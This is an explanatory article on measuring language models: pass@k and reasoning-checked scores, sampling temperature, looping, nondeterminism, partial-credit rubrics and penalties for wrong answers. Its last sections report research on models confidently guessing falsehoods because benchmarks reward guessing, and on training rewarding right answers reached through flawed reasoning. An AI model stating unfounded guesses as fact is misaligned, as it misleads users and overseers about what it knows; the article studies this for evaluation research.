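They also read the reasoning behind rare successes. Among grade-school problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, 24 of 25 had at least one correct answer with valid reasoning. For similarly hard AIME problems, five of six did, with one unclear case left out. The trained models did no better, at 23 of 25 and four of six. This is the best evidence that success across many samples is often more than luck, though six AIME problems is a very small sample.

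### Counting only answers with sound reasoning

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed counting an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They call this score CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning before an answer. The counting formula stays the same, but c now excludes correct answers with flawed reasoning. In the car-wash trials, four of the six successes might have failed this test.

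People can't read hundreds of thousands of solutions, so Wen and colleagues used a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to check each piece of reasoning several times for accuracy and completeness. They reported three scores, which required at least one, a majority, or all of these checks to be favourable. They also reviewed some of the model's verdicts on the hardest problems by hand.

By ordinary pass@k, the base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with its trained version, but when the reasoning also had to be correct, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The gap was widest on AIME 2025, which was released too late to be in the base model's training data. The advantage was less clear on two easier tests, because the base model soon produced sound solutions too, and training brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues write that training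 encourages correct reasoning "for all values of K", which describes the AIME results better than the full set.

They also explain how a reward for right answers could improve reasoning that the checker never examines. If sound reasoning leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does, solutions that use it earn above-average rewards, and training makes them more common. But even late in their own training run, when the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly nearly every time, a substantial share of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

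If the judge makes occasional mistakes, luck becomes a problem again at large k. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through bad reasoning in 1% of attempts, and the judge wrongly approves one in 20 of those. The chance of a wrong approval is then 0.0005 per attempt, but about 40% over 1,024 attempts. Requiring every verdict to be favourable reduces this risk but makes the judge more likely to reject sound reasoning that skips a step. This may affect base models more, since nobody has trained them to show their work. The AIME results seriously challenge the claim that base models can already do everything their trained versions can, but they would be stronger if human judges checked a random sample.

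### When a thousand failures are not enough

Repeated failure is also weaker evidence of a missing capability than it seems, because every attempt shares the same conditions. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) compares how well models recall facts with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, models found answers that they had effectively never reached without it, and the gap often widened as the number of attempts grew. An evaluator who sampled a thousand times with reasoning switched off might have concluded that the models lacked the knowledge. The paper also cites earlier work in which models had a fact stored internally but failed to produce it in large-scale sampling.

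Yang points out that even under fixed conditions, 256 failed attempts can't distinguish a problem the model has a 0.001 probability of solving on each attempt from one where that probability is 0.00001. With 4,096 attempts, the model would have a 98% chance of solving the first problem at least once and a 4% chance of solving the second.

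## How sampling temperature changes the measured score

A count of successes in 1,000 attempts applies only to the temperature the evaluator used for sampling. Changing the temperature can turn a question the model always fails into one it often solves, or the reverse.

For every token it might write next, a model computes a score, z. The sampling software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of a token = exp(z/T) / (sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens)

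T is the temperature. Only the differences between scores matter, and dividing by T stretches or shrinks them. A token that scores one point above another is 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5, 2.7 times as likely at T = 1 and 1.6 times as likely at T = 2. The table shows the rounded probabilities for a vocabulary of three tokens.

| Temperature | Token with score 2 | Token with score 1 | Token with score 0 |
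|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy decoding) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the highest-scoring token every time, which is greedy decoding.

Suppose the whole answer is one token. If the right token ranks first, greedy decoding scores 100%, while sampling at T = 1 scores 67%. If the right token ranks second, greedy decoding scores 0% even if the evaluator repeats the question many times, but ten samples at T = 1 include the right answer at least once 94% of the time. In both cases the model gives the right token a probability between 0 and 1, but greedy decoding can only score 0% or 100%.

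On a test with one question of each kind, greedy decoding scores 50%. The average pass rate (pass@1) falls only to 49% at T = 0.5 and 45% at T = 1, even though the success rate on each question changes a lot. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts (pass@10) rises from 50% under greedy decoding to 86% and 97% at the same two temperatures. Temperature would therefore seem to matter far more to an evaluator who reports pass@10 than to one who reports pass@1.

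A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, nearly all of them implausible at any given point. If 50,000 tokens that each score −12 replace the third token, together they get 3% of the probability at T = 1 and 97% at T = 2. The second-ranked token's chance rises from 12% at T = 0.5 to 26% at T = 1, then drops to about 1% at T = 2. So raising the temperature a little can help a model reach an answer it ranks second, but raising it too far produces gibberish.

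### Why long answers behave less simply

Temperature affects every token, so small risks of error add up. If each token of a 200-token answer has a 0.1% chance of an error that ruins the answer, 82% of answers avoid one. If the chance is 1%, only 13% do. *The Communication Bottleneck* (2026) shows this pattern in Phi-4, a Microsoft model, on a task that required nested expressions to be converted to text and back intact. Accuracy on expressions nested five levels deep fell from 34.6% with greedy decoding to 12.7% at T = 1, while accuracy on expressions two levels deep stayed between 53% and 63% at every temperature.

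Random sampling can also raise the score on long answers, because choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely answer. Suppose that at T = 1 a model starts 55% of its responses to the car-wash question with the distance and 45% with the car. If the responses that start with the distance end in "drive", the correct answer, one time in eight, and those that start with the car always do, then 52% of all responses are correct. But greedy decoding starts with the distance, ends in "walk", and scores 0%.

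A greedy failure on a long answer may therefore show only that the likeliest opening was a bad one.

### Different temperatures for different scores

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, measured how temperature affected Codex's scores on 164 programming problems. For a version with 679 million parameters, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of samples at higher temperatures, since only one sample has to work for pass@100. The best temperature also depends on the model. *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code* (2022) reports that a temperature of 0.8 lowered pass@100 for a model with 2.7 billion parameters, perhaps because its samples became too varied to be correct.

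Average scores are much less sensitive to temperature. In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) tested nine models on 100 multiple-choice questions, with ten attempts per question at each temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They also tested GPT-3.5 on a 1,000-question version. They found no statistically significant effect on accuracy in this range for any of the nine. Above 1, GPT-3.5's text quickly became incoherent, and its accuracy reached zero at around 1.6. They recommended temperature zero for solving problems because it made results easier to reproduce with no apparent drawback.

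Two of the ten subjects in the larger exam, law-school logic puzzles and SAT mathematics, did show significant differences between temperatures. When Renze and Guven looked closer, they found that the model got individual problems either always right or always wrong at temperature zero, and sometimes right from 0.1 upwards, while the average stayed about the same, as in the two-question example. The main result is better read as "no large effect on the average" than as "no effect", because their statistical test treats the scores at each temperature as if they came from different questions, which makes small changes hard to detect, and most of the models' scores did fall slightly as temperature rose.

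Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, argue that average accuracy hides the effect of temperature on hard questions. They gave four of Alibaba's small Qwen3 models 1,024 attempts at each question at each of 12 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2. Average accuracy was nearly the same at every temperature. But the share of questions solved at least once was 7.3 percentage points higher, averaged over models and tests, when attempts at all temperatures were counted than when only those at 0.6 were.

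Pooling 12 temperatures also means making 12 times as many attempts. To check whether the extra attempts explained the gain, Wu and colleagues ran one model 13,312 times per question at a single temperature on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. This produced a few more right answers, but GPT-5, which they used as a judge, rejected the reasoning behind them. The control is sensible, but it covers one model and one short test. The study's largest gain, 18 points, came on a multiple-choice test, where they did not check for lucky guesses in the same way.

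They also say that some hard questions are solvable only at particular temperatures. Their example is a problem that a model solved in two of 1,024 attempts at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. This is weak evidence of a difference, because if the success rate were the same at both temperatures, the model would still fail every attempt at 0.9 about 14% of the time.

### The shape of the curve

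Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) provide the best evidence on single questions in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*. They ran four models with up to 20 billion parameters on three tests, in programming, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. For each question they typically drew 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, enough to plot the probability of success against temperature.

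At temperature zero, the success probability on a question is either 1 or 0, apart from technical noise. In nearly all the curves, a probability that started at 1 fell steadily as temperature rose, while one that started at 0 climbed to a single peak and then fell. The average score on a test that contains both kinds of question can easily stay flat, because gains on one kind cancel losses on the other.

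In one common pattern, a question's pass rate is 0 at temperature zero and peaks at a temperature just above it. These tend to be easy questions, which the model usually gets right once a little randomness lets it avoid the wrong answer that greedy decoding produces. An evaluator who used only greedy decoding would record a failure on each of them.

Orly and colleagues also found that the same temperatures work well for more questions than the idea of temperature-specific questions suggests. They calculated the best possible mix of temperatures for each number of attempts. At some numbers of attempts, this mix beat any single temperature used throughout by about 10%, but most of the advantage disappeared if the evaluator chose a single temperature for each number of attempts.

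Mixing temperatures leaves fewer attempts at each one. Suppose two questions need different temperatures. Each has a success probability of 0.02 at its own best temperature, almost zero at the other's, and 0.012 at a compromise between them. With 100 attempts per question, splitting them evenly between the two best temperatures gives each question 50 useful attempts and a 64% chance of at least one success. Using the compromise for all 100 gives a 70% chance. Splitting works better only when the success probability at the best temperature is more than about twice what it is at the compromise.

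Orly and colleagues also have an explanation for why the best temperature changes with k. Questions that need far fewer than k attempts get solved at almost any reasonable temperature, and questions that need far more stay unsolved. Temperature therefore matters mainly for questions that take roughly k attempts. Pass@1 and pass@100 scores depend on different questions, which may have different best temperatures.

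### Reasoning models that go round in circles

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before answering, and at low temperatures they often get stuck repeating themselves. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open models on AIME problems, with 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times. At temperature 0 (greedy decoding), a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. For every reasoning model tested, looping decreased as temperature rose.

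Much of the looping seems to come from imperfect learning. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small "student" model trained on the solutions of a larger "teacher", looped in 30% of its greedy responses, against 4% for the teacher. Pipis and colleagues propose a mechanism. Suppose the teacher moves on to the next step of a proof 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact 30% of the time. A student that hasn't learned which of five possible steps is right spreads the 70% evenly, giving each step 14%, but still gives 30% to restating. Greedy decoding then restates the fact, arrives at a similar position and restates it again. Sampling at T = 1 takes the right step 14% of the time, so it eventually escapes. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this kind of looping in small networks trained on an artificial path-finding puzzle, and found that higher temperatures reduced it.

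Loops can lower the score a good deal. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a heavily compressed version of Qwen3-32B that scored 60.6% with greedy decoding and 65.0% at T = 0.6. The share of responses that reached the length limit fell from 26% to 13%. A compressed 8-billion-parameter model scored 16% to 17% at both settings, and nearly all of its responses looped or reached the limit.

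By Millière and Rathkopf's criterion, greedy decoding only partly excuses a failure. Raising the temperature removes many of the failures, which supports the excuse, but Pipis and colleagues call it a stopgap. The loops start from steps that the model has learned badly, and the student models' answers remained longer than the teacher's even at temperatures where the students seldom looped.

Renze and Guven's advice to use temperature zero therefore doesn't apply to these models. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1.

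### When the provider fixes the setting

Some developers now discourage evaluators from changing the temperature or prevent them from doing so. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends the default of 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse reasoning. The setting has no effect on two later models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to a blog post by the software developer Schmalbach. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, lists temperature as unsupported for Claude Opus 4.7, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists it as unsupported for Claude 5 Sonnet. The older Sonnet 4.6 still accepted values other than the default in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*.

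Whether an evaluator notices that a temperature setting is unsupported depends on how the service handles it. In *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error message that appears when a program asks for a temperature of 0.2, so an evaluator would see the problem at once. OpenRouter instead ignores the setting, according to its notices, so an evaluator who asks for temperature zero gets answers at the default temperature and may publish the score as the result of greedy decoding.

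Comparisons between companies' models have to mix temperature settings when some models' temperature can't be adjusted. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) used a temperature of 0.6 for writing proofs and 0.01 for checking them on some models, but left OpenAI's and Google's models at their defaults. *EHR-RobustGym* (2026), a test of clinical reasoning, ran each adjustable model twice at zero and twice at 0.6, and GPT-5.4 four times at its default. It notes that the resulting pass@k describes this combination of runs, not any single temperature. For example, if a model never solves a question at zero but solves it 30% of the time at 0.6, two runs at each setting would include a success 51% of the time, compared with 76% for four runs at 0.6.

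### Why temperature zero still gives varying answers

The same prompt can produce different answers even under greedy decoding, which in theory involves no chance and whose output Jiang and colleagues describe as deterministic. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a 2025 experiment in which Qwen3-235B received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different responses. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens and first differed at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

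The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10^20 from 10^20 first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. The order can change because a server handles many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which it adds numbers. Other people's traffic can therefore shift a token's score very slightly. The shift matters only when the top two tokens are almost tied. The model may then pick the other token, and every later token follows from a different text. Many people instead blame parallel processors that finish their work in an unpredictable order, but Thinking Machines Lab found that this plays no part in the ordinary running of a language model.

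When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. The new calculations were slower, and a separate test job took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar fix for SGLang, another program for running models. Fifty trials of a single prompt gave three or four different outputs in the normal mode and one in the deterministic mode.

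If an evaluator repeats a test at temperature zero and sees small differences between runs, those differences come from noise in the server and are little evidence of how often the model would succeed at T = 1. Perfect agreement between runs doesn't show that the model strongly prefers its answer either, because greedy decoding takes the most probable token however small its lead.

### Part of the model or part of the test?

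Harding and Sharadin treat temperature as a background condition, like the lighting when Kevin inspects his vases. The formula supports this because temperature never changes the order in which a model ranks the next tokens, and it adds no information about the question.

A model that only scores tokens has no probability of solving a problem until someone chooses a rule for turning those scores into text. Temperature is part of that rule, and at a high enough temperature every model becomes nearly as random as UNIFORM. Any claim that a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem therefore depends on the temperature, even when nobody mentions it.

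Harding and Sharadin also suggest that a feature that stays the same in every evaluation can reasonably count as part of the model. By that rule, temperature is a test condition for Qwen3, which anyone can download and run at any setting, but part of the model for outsiders testing Claude 5 Sonnet, who can't change it. Because the classification depends on who controls the setting, it is more useful to ask what claim the score is meant to support.

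An evaluator may tune the temperature if the claim is that a model *can* do something under suitable conditions. A score of zero with greedy decoding then doesn't prove that the model can't do it. But if the claim is about a product, she has to test it at the temperature its users get, because a better score at another temperature is irrelevant to them.

Even in the first case, she shouldn't choose the temperature by looking at the score she will report. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly at all ten temperatures she tries. If she asks 100 questions once at each temperature and reports the best result, she will report about 58% on average. Choosing a separate temperature for each question would be worse, because she would be using the answer key to choose among the model's answers. She can avoid both problems by tuning the temperature on other questions.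 Orly and colleagues found that this usually reduces the score only slightly. Even when they tuned on a very different mix of easy and hard questions from the test's, the loss was under 10% in roughly nine cases out of ten.

Readers can interpret a score only if the evaluator states the settings behind it, and *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* calls temperature an "under-standardized evaluation choice". The evaluator might write: "62% pass@1, averaged over ten attempts at each of 500 questions, at temperature 0.6, chosen on a separate set of questions; each token drawn from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability; 4% of responses cut off at 32,000 tokens." The report should also give the exact model version and the prompt. For a score at temperature zero, it should include the software that ran the model and whether repeated runs agreed. If the provider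 hides or overrides the temperature, the evaluator should say so and give the test date, because the provider may later change the default.

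## Partial credit for answers that are partly right

A pass rate counts every answer as right or wrong, but much of the work people give models can be partly right. Suppose an accountant checks a model's month-end reports against ten criteria, such as a correct cash balance, and finds that the average report meets six. The model may have met the same six criteria in every report, or it may have met all ten in 60% of the reports and none in the rest.

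| | Same six criteria met in all ten runs | All ten criteria met in six runs, none in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of criteria met | 60% | 60% |
| pass@1 | 0% | 60% |
| pass@10, if the pattern continues | 0% | Over 99.9% |
| Likely problem | The model lacks some knowledge, tool or file | The model can do the task but not dependably |
| What would help | Supplying whatever is missing | Retrying with a checker, or finding out what goes wrong in the bad runs |

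The 60% on the left is partial credit for reports that are each partly right, while the 60% on the right is an average over attempts that each succeed or fail completely.

To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to keep the result for each criterion in each run, not just the average for each criterion. A model that meets each criterion in 60% of runs, independently of the others, has the same averages as the model on the right but writes a perfect report in only 0.6% of runs (0.6 to the tenth power).

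### Rubrics, milestones and marks for a proof

Evaluators usually give partial credit with a rubric, a list of things that a good answer should contain. For *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), accounting experts wrote rubrics for 160 bookkeeping tasks at ten invented companies. The average task has 13.7 equally weighted criteria. Each criterion concerns one fact or judgment in the final answer, and a language model marks it as met or not met. In a check on 1,687 criteria, the language model's marks agreed with the majority of three experts 97.1% of the time.

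Evaluators can also give agents credit for milestones, which are changes the agent has to make. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, does this in AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 office tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. At the end of a run, its software checks the state of the programs against objectives, which the agent has to make true, and guardrails, which are true at the start and must stay true. Only objectives earn credit, which makes sense because an agent that did nothing would satisfy every guardrail.

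Olympiad markers give a mathematical proof between 0 and 7 points. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) shows how to ask a language model to do the same. The model receives a reference solution and a marking scheme that lists checkpoints, items that earn no points, and deductions. It has to treat the scheme as advice, since a valid proof may take a different route.

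Grading a model's reasoning can give a very different score from checking only its final answer. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a solution in which a model analysed several cases correctly but ended with a wrong expression that contradicted its earlier reasoning. Exact match would give this solution zero, the same as a blank page, while a marking scheme can give credit for the correct cases. Exact match can also give full marks to a solution with flawed reasoning, and Wen and colleagues found many right answers of this kind.

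Partial marks, however, depend on the marker's accuracy. Without a reference solution and marking scheme, a marker based on OpenAI's model o3 gave higher scores than human markers in over 60% of cases. On average, it scored proofs worth 0 to 2 points 1.7 points too high and proofs worth 5 to 7 points 0.8 points too low, which narrowed the gap between bad and good proofs by about 2.5 points. Of the 20 largest disagreements, 16 involved polished proofs with fundamental logical errors. The automated marker was also sometimes too harsh on solutions that began with a wrong approach and then started again with a valid proof, as models' solutions often do. It gave some of these close to zero, while human markers judged only the final argument.

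### The same accounting runs, scored four ways

Benchek and colleagues ran nine models eight times on each accounting task. The table shows six of the models. The share of criteria met comes from three of the eight runs. In the other columns, an answer passes only if it meets every criterion.

| Model | Share of criteria met | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 20.1% | 1.9% |
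| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6% | 7.7% | 21.5% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5% | 8.4% | 17.9% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0% | 4.1% | 13.7% | 0.7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 40.8% | 4.1% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.4% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0% |

Claude Fable 5 leads on criteria met and pass@1, Muse Spark on pass@8, and GPT-5.6 Sol on pass^8. The last two leads mean little, because the margins of error on pass@8 are about six points either way and GPT-5.6 Sol's lead on pass^8 is about one task.

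The changes in the gaps between models are more informative. Claude Opus 4.8 met 85% as many criteria as Claude Fable 5 but completed fewer than half as many tasks in a single run. It also met noticeably more criteria than Grok 4.5, though the two had the same pass@1. Qwen met nearly a quarter of the criteria but almost never finished a task.

Claude Fable 5 had both of the problems in the first table. On about 80% of tasks, it never produced a perfect answer in eight attempts, so its points there came entirely from partly right work. On the other 20%, a little under half of its runs were perfect (9.5/20.1), so retrying could help.

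Requiring an answer to meet every criterion also magnifies the effect of the automated marker's errors. When the experts judged a criterion met, the marker also marked it as met 97.4% of the time. If its errors were independent, a perfect answer to a task with ten criteria, the median number, would get full marks only 77% of the time, and eight perfect answers would all get full marks only 12% of the time. The errors probably cluster on a few ambiguous criteria, so perfect answers would lose full marks less often than this. Even so, pass^8 probably understates how consistent the models were, while the same errors hardly affect the average share of criteria met.

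The scores are low partly because Benchek and colleagues selected for difficult tasks. They started with 599 candidates and kept the companies whose tasks three strong models did worst on, so the results are weak evidence of how much ordinary bookkeeping a model could do.

### When part of the work has value

Partial credit is a fair measure of usefulness when each part is worth having without the rest. A model that enters six of ten invoices correctly saves a bookkeeper six entries if she can tell which six are right. If she has to check all ten against the originals, she may save no time.

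In other tasks, a partly correct answer is worth little. Benchek and colleagues describe a task in which Muse Spark had to check whether a law firm had recorded its clients' costs correctly. It confirmed that several balances agreed and found a minor labelling mistake. But it missed the main error, which was that the firm had recorded $23,500 in fees as an expense instead of an asset, and it concluded that the ledger needed no adjustment. The answer met 11 of the 24 criteria and scored 46%, even though a firm that relied on it would have left its accounts wrong.

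Work that is useless to a customer can still be evidence of progress. Every model failed the same 93 of the 160 accounting tasks in every run, so partial credit can distinguish between models on those tasks where pass-or-fail scoring can't. Ranking the nine models by the share of criteria they met gives nearly the same order as ranking them by pass@1, which is some evidence that partial credit reflects the ability to complete tasks.

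That evidence concerns models as a group and doesn't show that a model with half the marks on a task is halfway to completing it. The marks may all come from the easy parts. Benchek and colleagues examined 74 low-scoring runs by the top three models and found that most failures were in reasoning and none were in tool use. Often a model found the right documents, calculated the right intermediate figures and then applied the wrong rule to them. A model could therefore improve at finding documents, gain marks and be no closer to a correct report. More marks on the step that usually causes the failure would be a better sign of progress. Edit distance has the same problem, since it gives a wrong sum more credit the fewer digits would have to change.

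Some tests combine partial credit with conditions that an answer must meet to score at all. In AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis gives an agent the share of objectives it completed, but zero if it broke any guardrail. In FrontierCode, a programming test, failing any "blocking" check reduces the score to zero. Artificial Analysis also has a test of questions about long PDF documents, in which an answer gets credit only if it meets every criterion. These rules suit different kinds of work. Partial credit makes sense for an agent that updates eight of ten customer records, but not if it also emails the wrong customer.

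### What examiners worked out

Schools gave partial credit long before anyone tested language models, and Masters (1982) proposed a statistical model for it in *A Rasch model for partial credit scoring*. It applies to questions on which a person can score 0, 1, 2 or more points. Write θ for the person's ability and δ_k for the difficulty parameter of the kth point. Among people of that ability who score either k − 1 or k points, the share who score k is:

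exp(θ − δ_k) / (1 + exp(θ − δ_k))

For example, suppose a question is worth two points and has parameters of −1 and 1. A person with ability 0 then has a 21% chance of scoring 0, a 58% chance of scoring 1 and a 21% chance of scoring 2. In *The Partial Credit Model and the One-Item Rating Scale Model*, Linacre defines the difficulty of the whole question as the ability at which the highest and lowest scores are equally likely, which is 0 here. Unlike a raw percentage, the partial credit model lets an evaluator put questions worth different numbers of points on one scale of ability.

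Verhelst and Verstralen argue in *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model* that it is a mistake to read each parameter as the difficulty of a successive step in a solution. In the example, lowering the second parameter from 1 to −3 raises the chance of scoring at least one point from 79% to 98%, but an easier second step can't help anyone to complete the first. Verhelst and Verstralen show that the model does suit a total of separate right-or-wrong marks, even if the marks depend on one another. It therefore describes a rubric like the accounting one better than it describes a proof in which each line builds on the last.

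Examiners also had to allow for luck. On a multiple-choice test with m options per question, the traditional correction for guessing subtracts 1/(m − 1) points for each wrong answer. Suppose a pupil knows 40 answers out of 100 and guesses the other 60 from four options each. She will get about 15 guesses right, for a raw score of 55. Subtracting a third of a point for each of her 45 wrong answers brings her score to 40. With this correction, blind guessing gains her nothing on average, but if she can rule out one wrong option, each guess gains her an average of a ninth of a point.

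Other statistical models also allow for bad luck. Their *slip* rate is the chance that someone who knows something answers wrongly anyway, and their *guess* rate is the chance that someone who doesn't know it answers correctly. In these terms, Austin's golfer slipped and Kenny's darts player made a lucky guess.

Suppose a model answers five four-option questions that all test the same skill, and gets three right. Let the slip rate be 10% and the guess rate 25%, and suppose the evaluator starts with even odds that the model has the skill.

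- If it has the skill, the chance of exactly three right answers is 10 × 0.9^3 × 0.1^2 = 0.073.
- If it lacks the skill, the chance is 10 × 0.25^3 × 0.75^2 = 0.088.
- The probability that it has the skill is therefore 0.073 / (0.073 + 0.088) = 45%.

The model scored well above the 25% expected from guessing, but the result slightly lowers the odds that it has the skill, because a model with the skill and a slip rate of 10% would rarely miss two questions in five. With a slip rate of 30%, the probability that it has the skill would be 78%. If the questions required written answers, with a slip rate of 10% and a guess rate of 1%, that probability would be 99.99%. Depending on the slip and guess rates, three right answers out of five can be weak evidence against the skill or very strong evidence for it.

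The calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the model either has the skill or lacks it. If the model got 60 out of 100 four-option questions right, the original rates would give only a 2% probability that it had the skill. But a model with a success rate of either 25% or 90% would score that far from its expected result less than once in a billion tests, so the evaluator should reject both descriptions. The model may have part of the skill, or a success probability between those rates. The guess rate also applies across different questions rather than to five attempts at one question, because a model that doesn't know an answer may keep choosing the same wrong one.

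### A price for wrong answers

Under right-or-wrong scoring, a model that says "I don't know" gets zero, and a guess can't do worse. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this helps explain why models still state plausible falsehoods, or "hallucinate". They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. A random date has about one chance in 365 of being right, so guessing has a higher expected score than saying "I don't know".

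Developers choose and tune models partly by their benchmark scores, so the scoring rule affects how models behave. A model that guesses when unsure ranks above an otherwise identical model that abstains. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, might score an "I don't know" below a fair answer with factual errors. They conclude that a few extra tests for hallucination won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

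They propose to state a confidence threshold, t, in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model that is right with probability p then has an expected score of:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t, so answering raises the expected score only above the threshold. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2.) The examiners' correction for guessing is the same rule with t = 1/m.

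In 2026, Kalai and colleagues published a revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It compares two OpenAI models on 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini was right on 20.6% and wrong on 76.8%, while GPT-5-mini was right on 16.0%, wrong on 20.8% and declined the rest. o4-mini is therefore more accurate, but if each wrong answer loses 1 point, it scores −56 and GPT-5-mini scores −5. When the prompt told both models always to answer, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, at 21.8% to 20.2%, so it was less accurate in the first comparison because it declined more questions, not because it knew less.

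The revised paper also tested a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. Ordinary accuracy fell for all four models, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy, but it raised all four scores when the question stated a penalty equivalent to 1 point.

### Adoption and objections

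Within months, Artificial Analysis adopted a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 factual questions to 36 models and subtracted the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. GPT-5 and Grok 4 were the most accurate, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus, at 36%, had the best net score because it gave fewer wrong answers. That score was only 4.8, and just three models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth, as Jackson and colleagues acknowledge.

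Scores have since risen a lot. In the November 2026 results of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, at 54, while Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The published figures imply that Gemini 4 Carbon was right on about 59% of questions and wrong on 5%, and that Claude Fable 5.1 was wrong on 22%. Claude Fable 5.1 would therefore lead if the penalty for a wrong answer were below about half a point.

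Artificial Analysis also includes this test in its general index of model ability, but wrong answers have little influence there. Accuracy on the test counts for 10% of the index, and another 5% depends on the hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly among those it doesn't get right. Several other parts of the index use ordinary pass rates, under which a model gains nothing by declining to answer.

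The choice of penalty is hard to justify in general. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests systems that look up documents before they answer, deducts 4 points for a wrong answer, so answering is worthwhile only above 80% confidence. It doesn't tell the systems about the penalty, because it aims to measure how they behave for ordinary customers. Kalai and colleagues want the rule stated so that a model can adapt to it, but they concede that real users rarely specify a threshold. They also acknowledge that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories. Their rule deducts the same number of points for a date that is wrong by a day as for one that is wrong by a century.

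A more damaging objection is that some models hardly respond to the stated penalty. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of small open models. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions they declined from 20% to 91%. But with that line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models decline slightly less often. Even when Moon told them the probability that an answer was right, they barely took the threshold into account.

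Larger models do somewhat better. The four leading models in the *Nature* paper declined more often as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored below zero, so declining every question would have scored higher. The type of question also matters. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports that 11 models never declined any of 1,273 medical questions, whatever penalty the prompt stated. GPT-4o declined 5% of graduate-level science questions with no penalty and 21% with a penalty of 100 points, which makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence.

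Developers could use the same penalty as a reward in training, but *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier attempts that failed to teach one model to follow every threshold.

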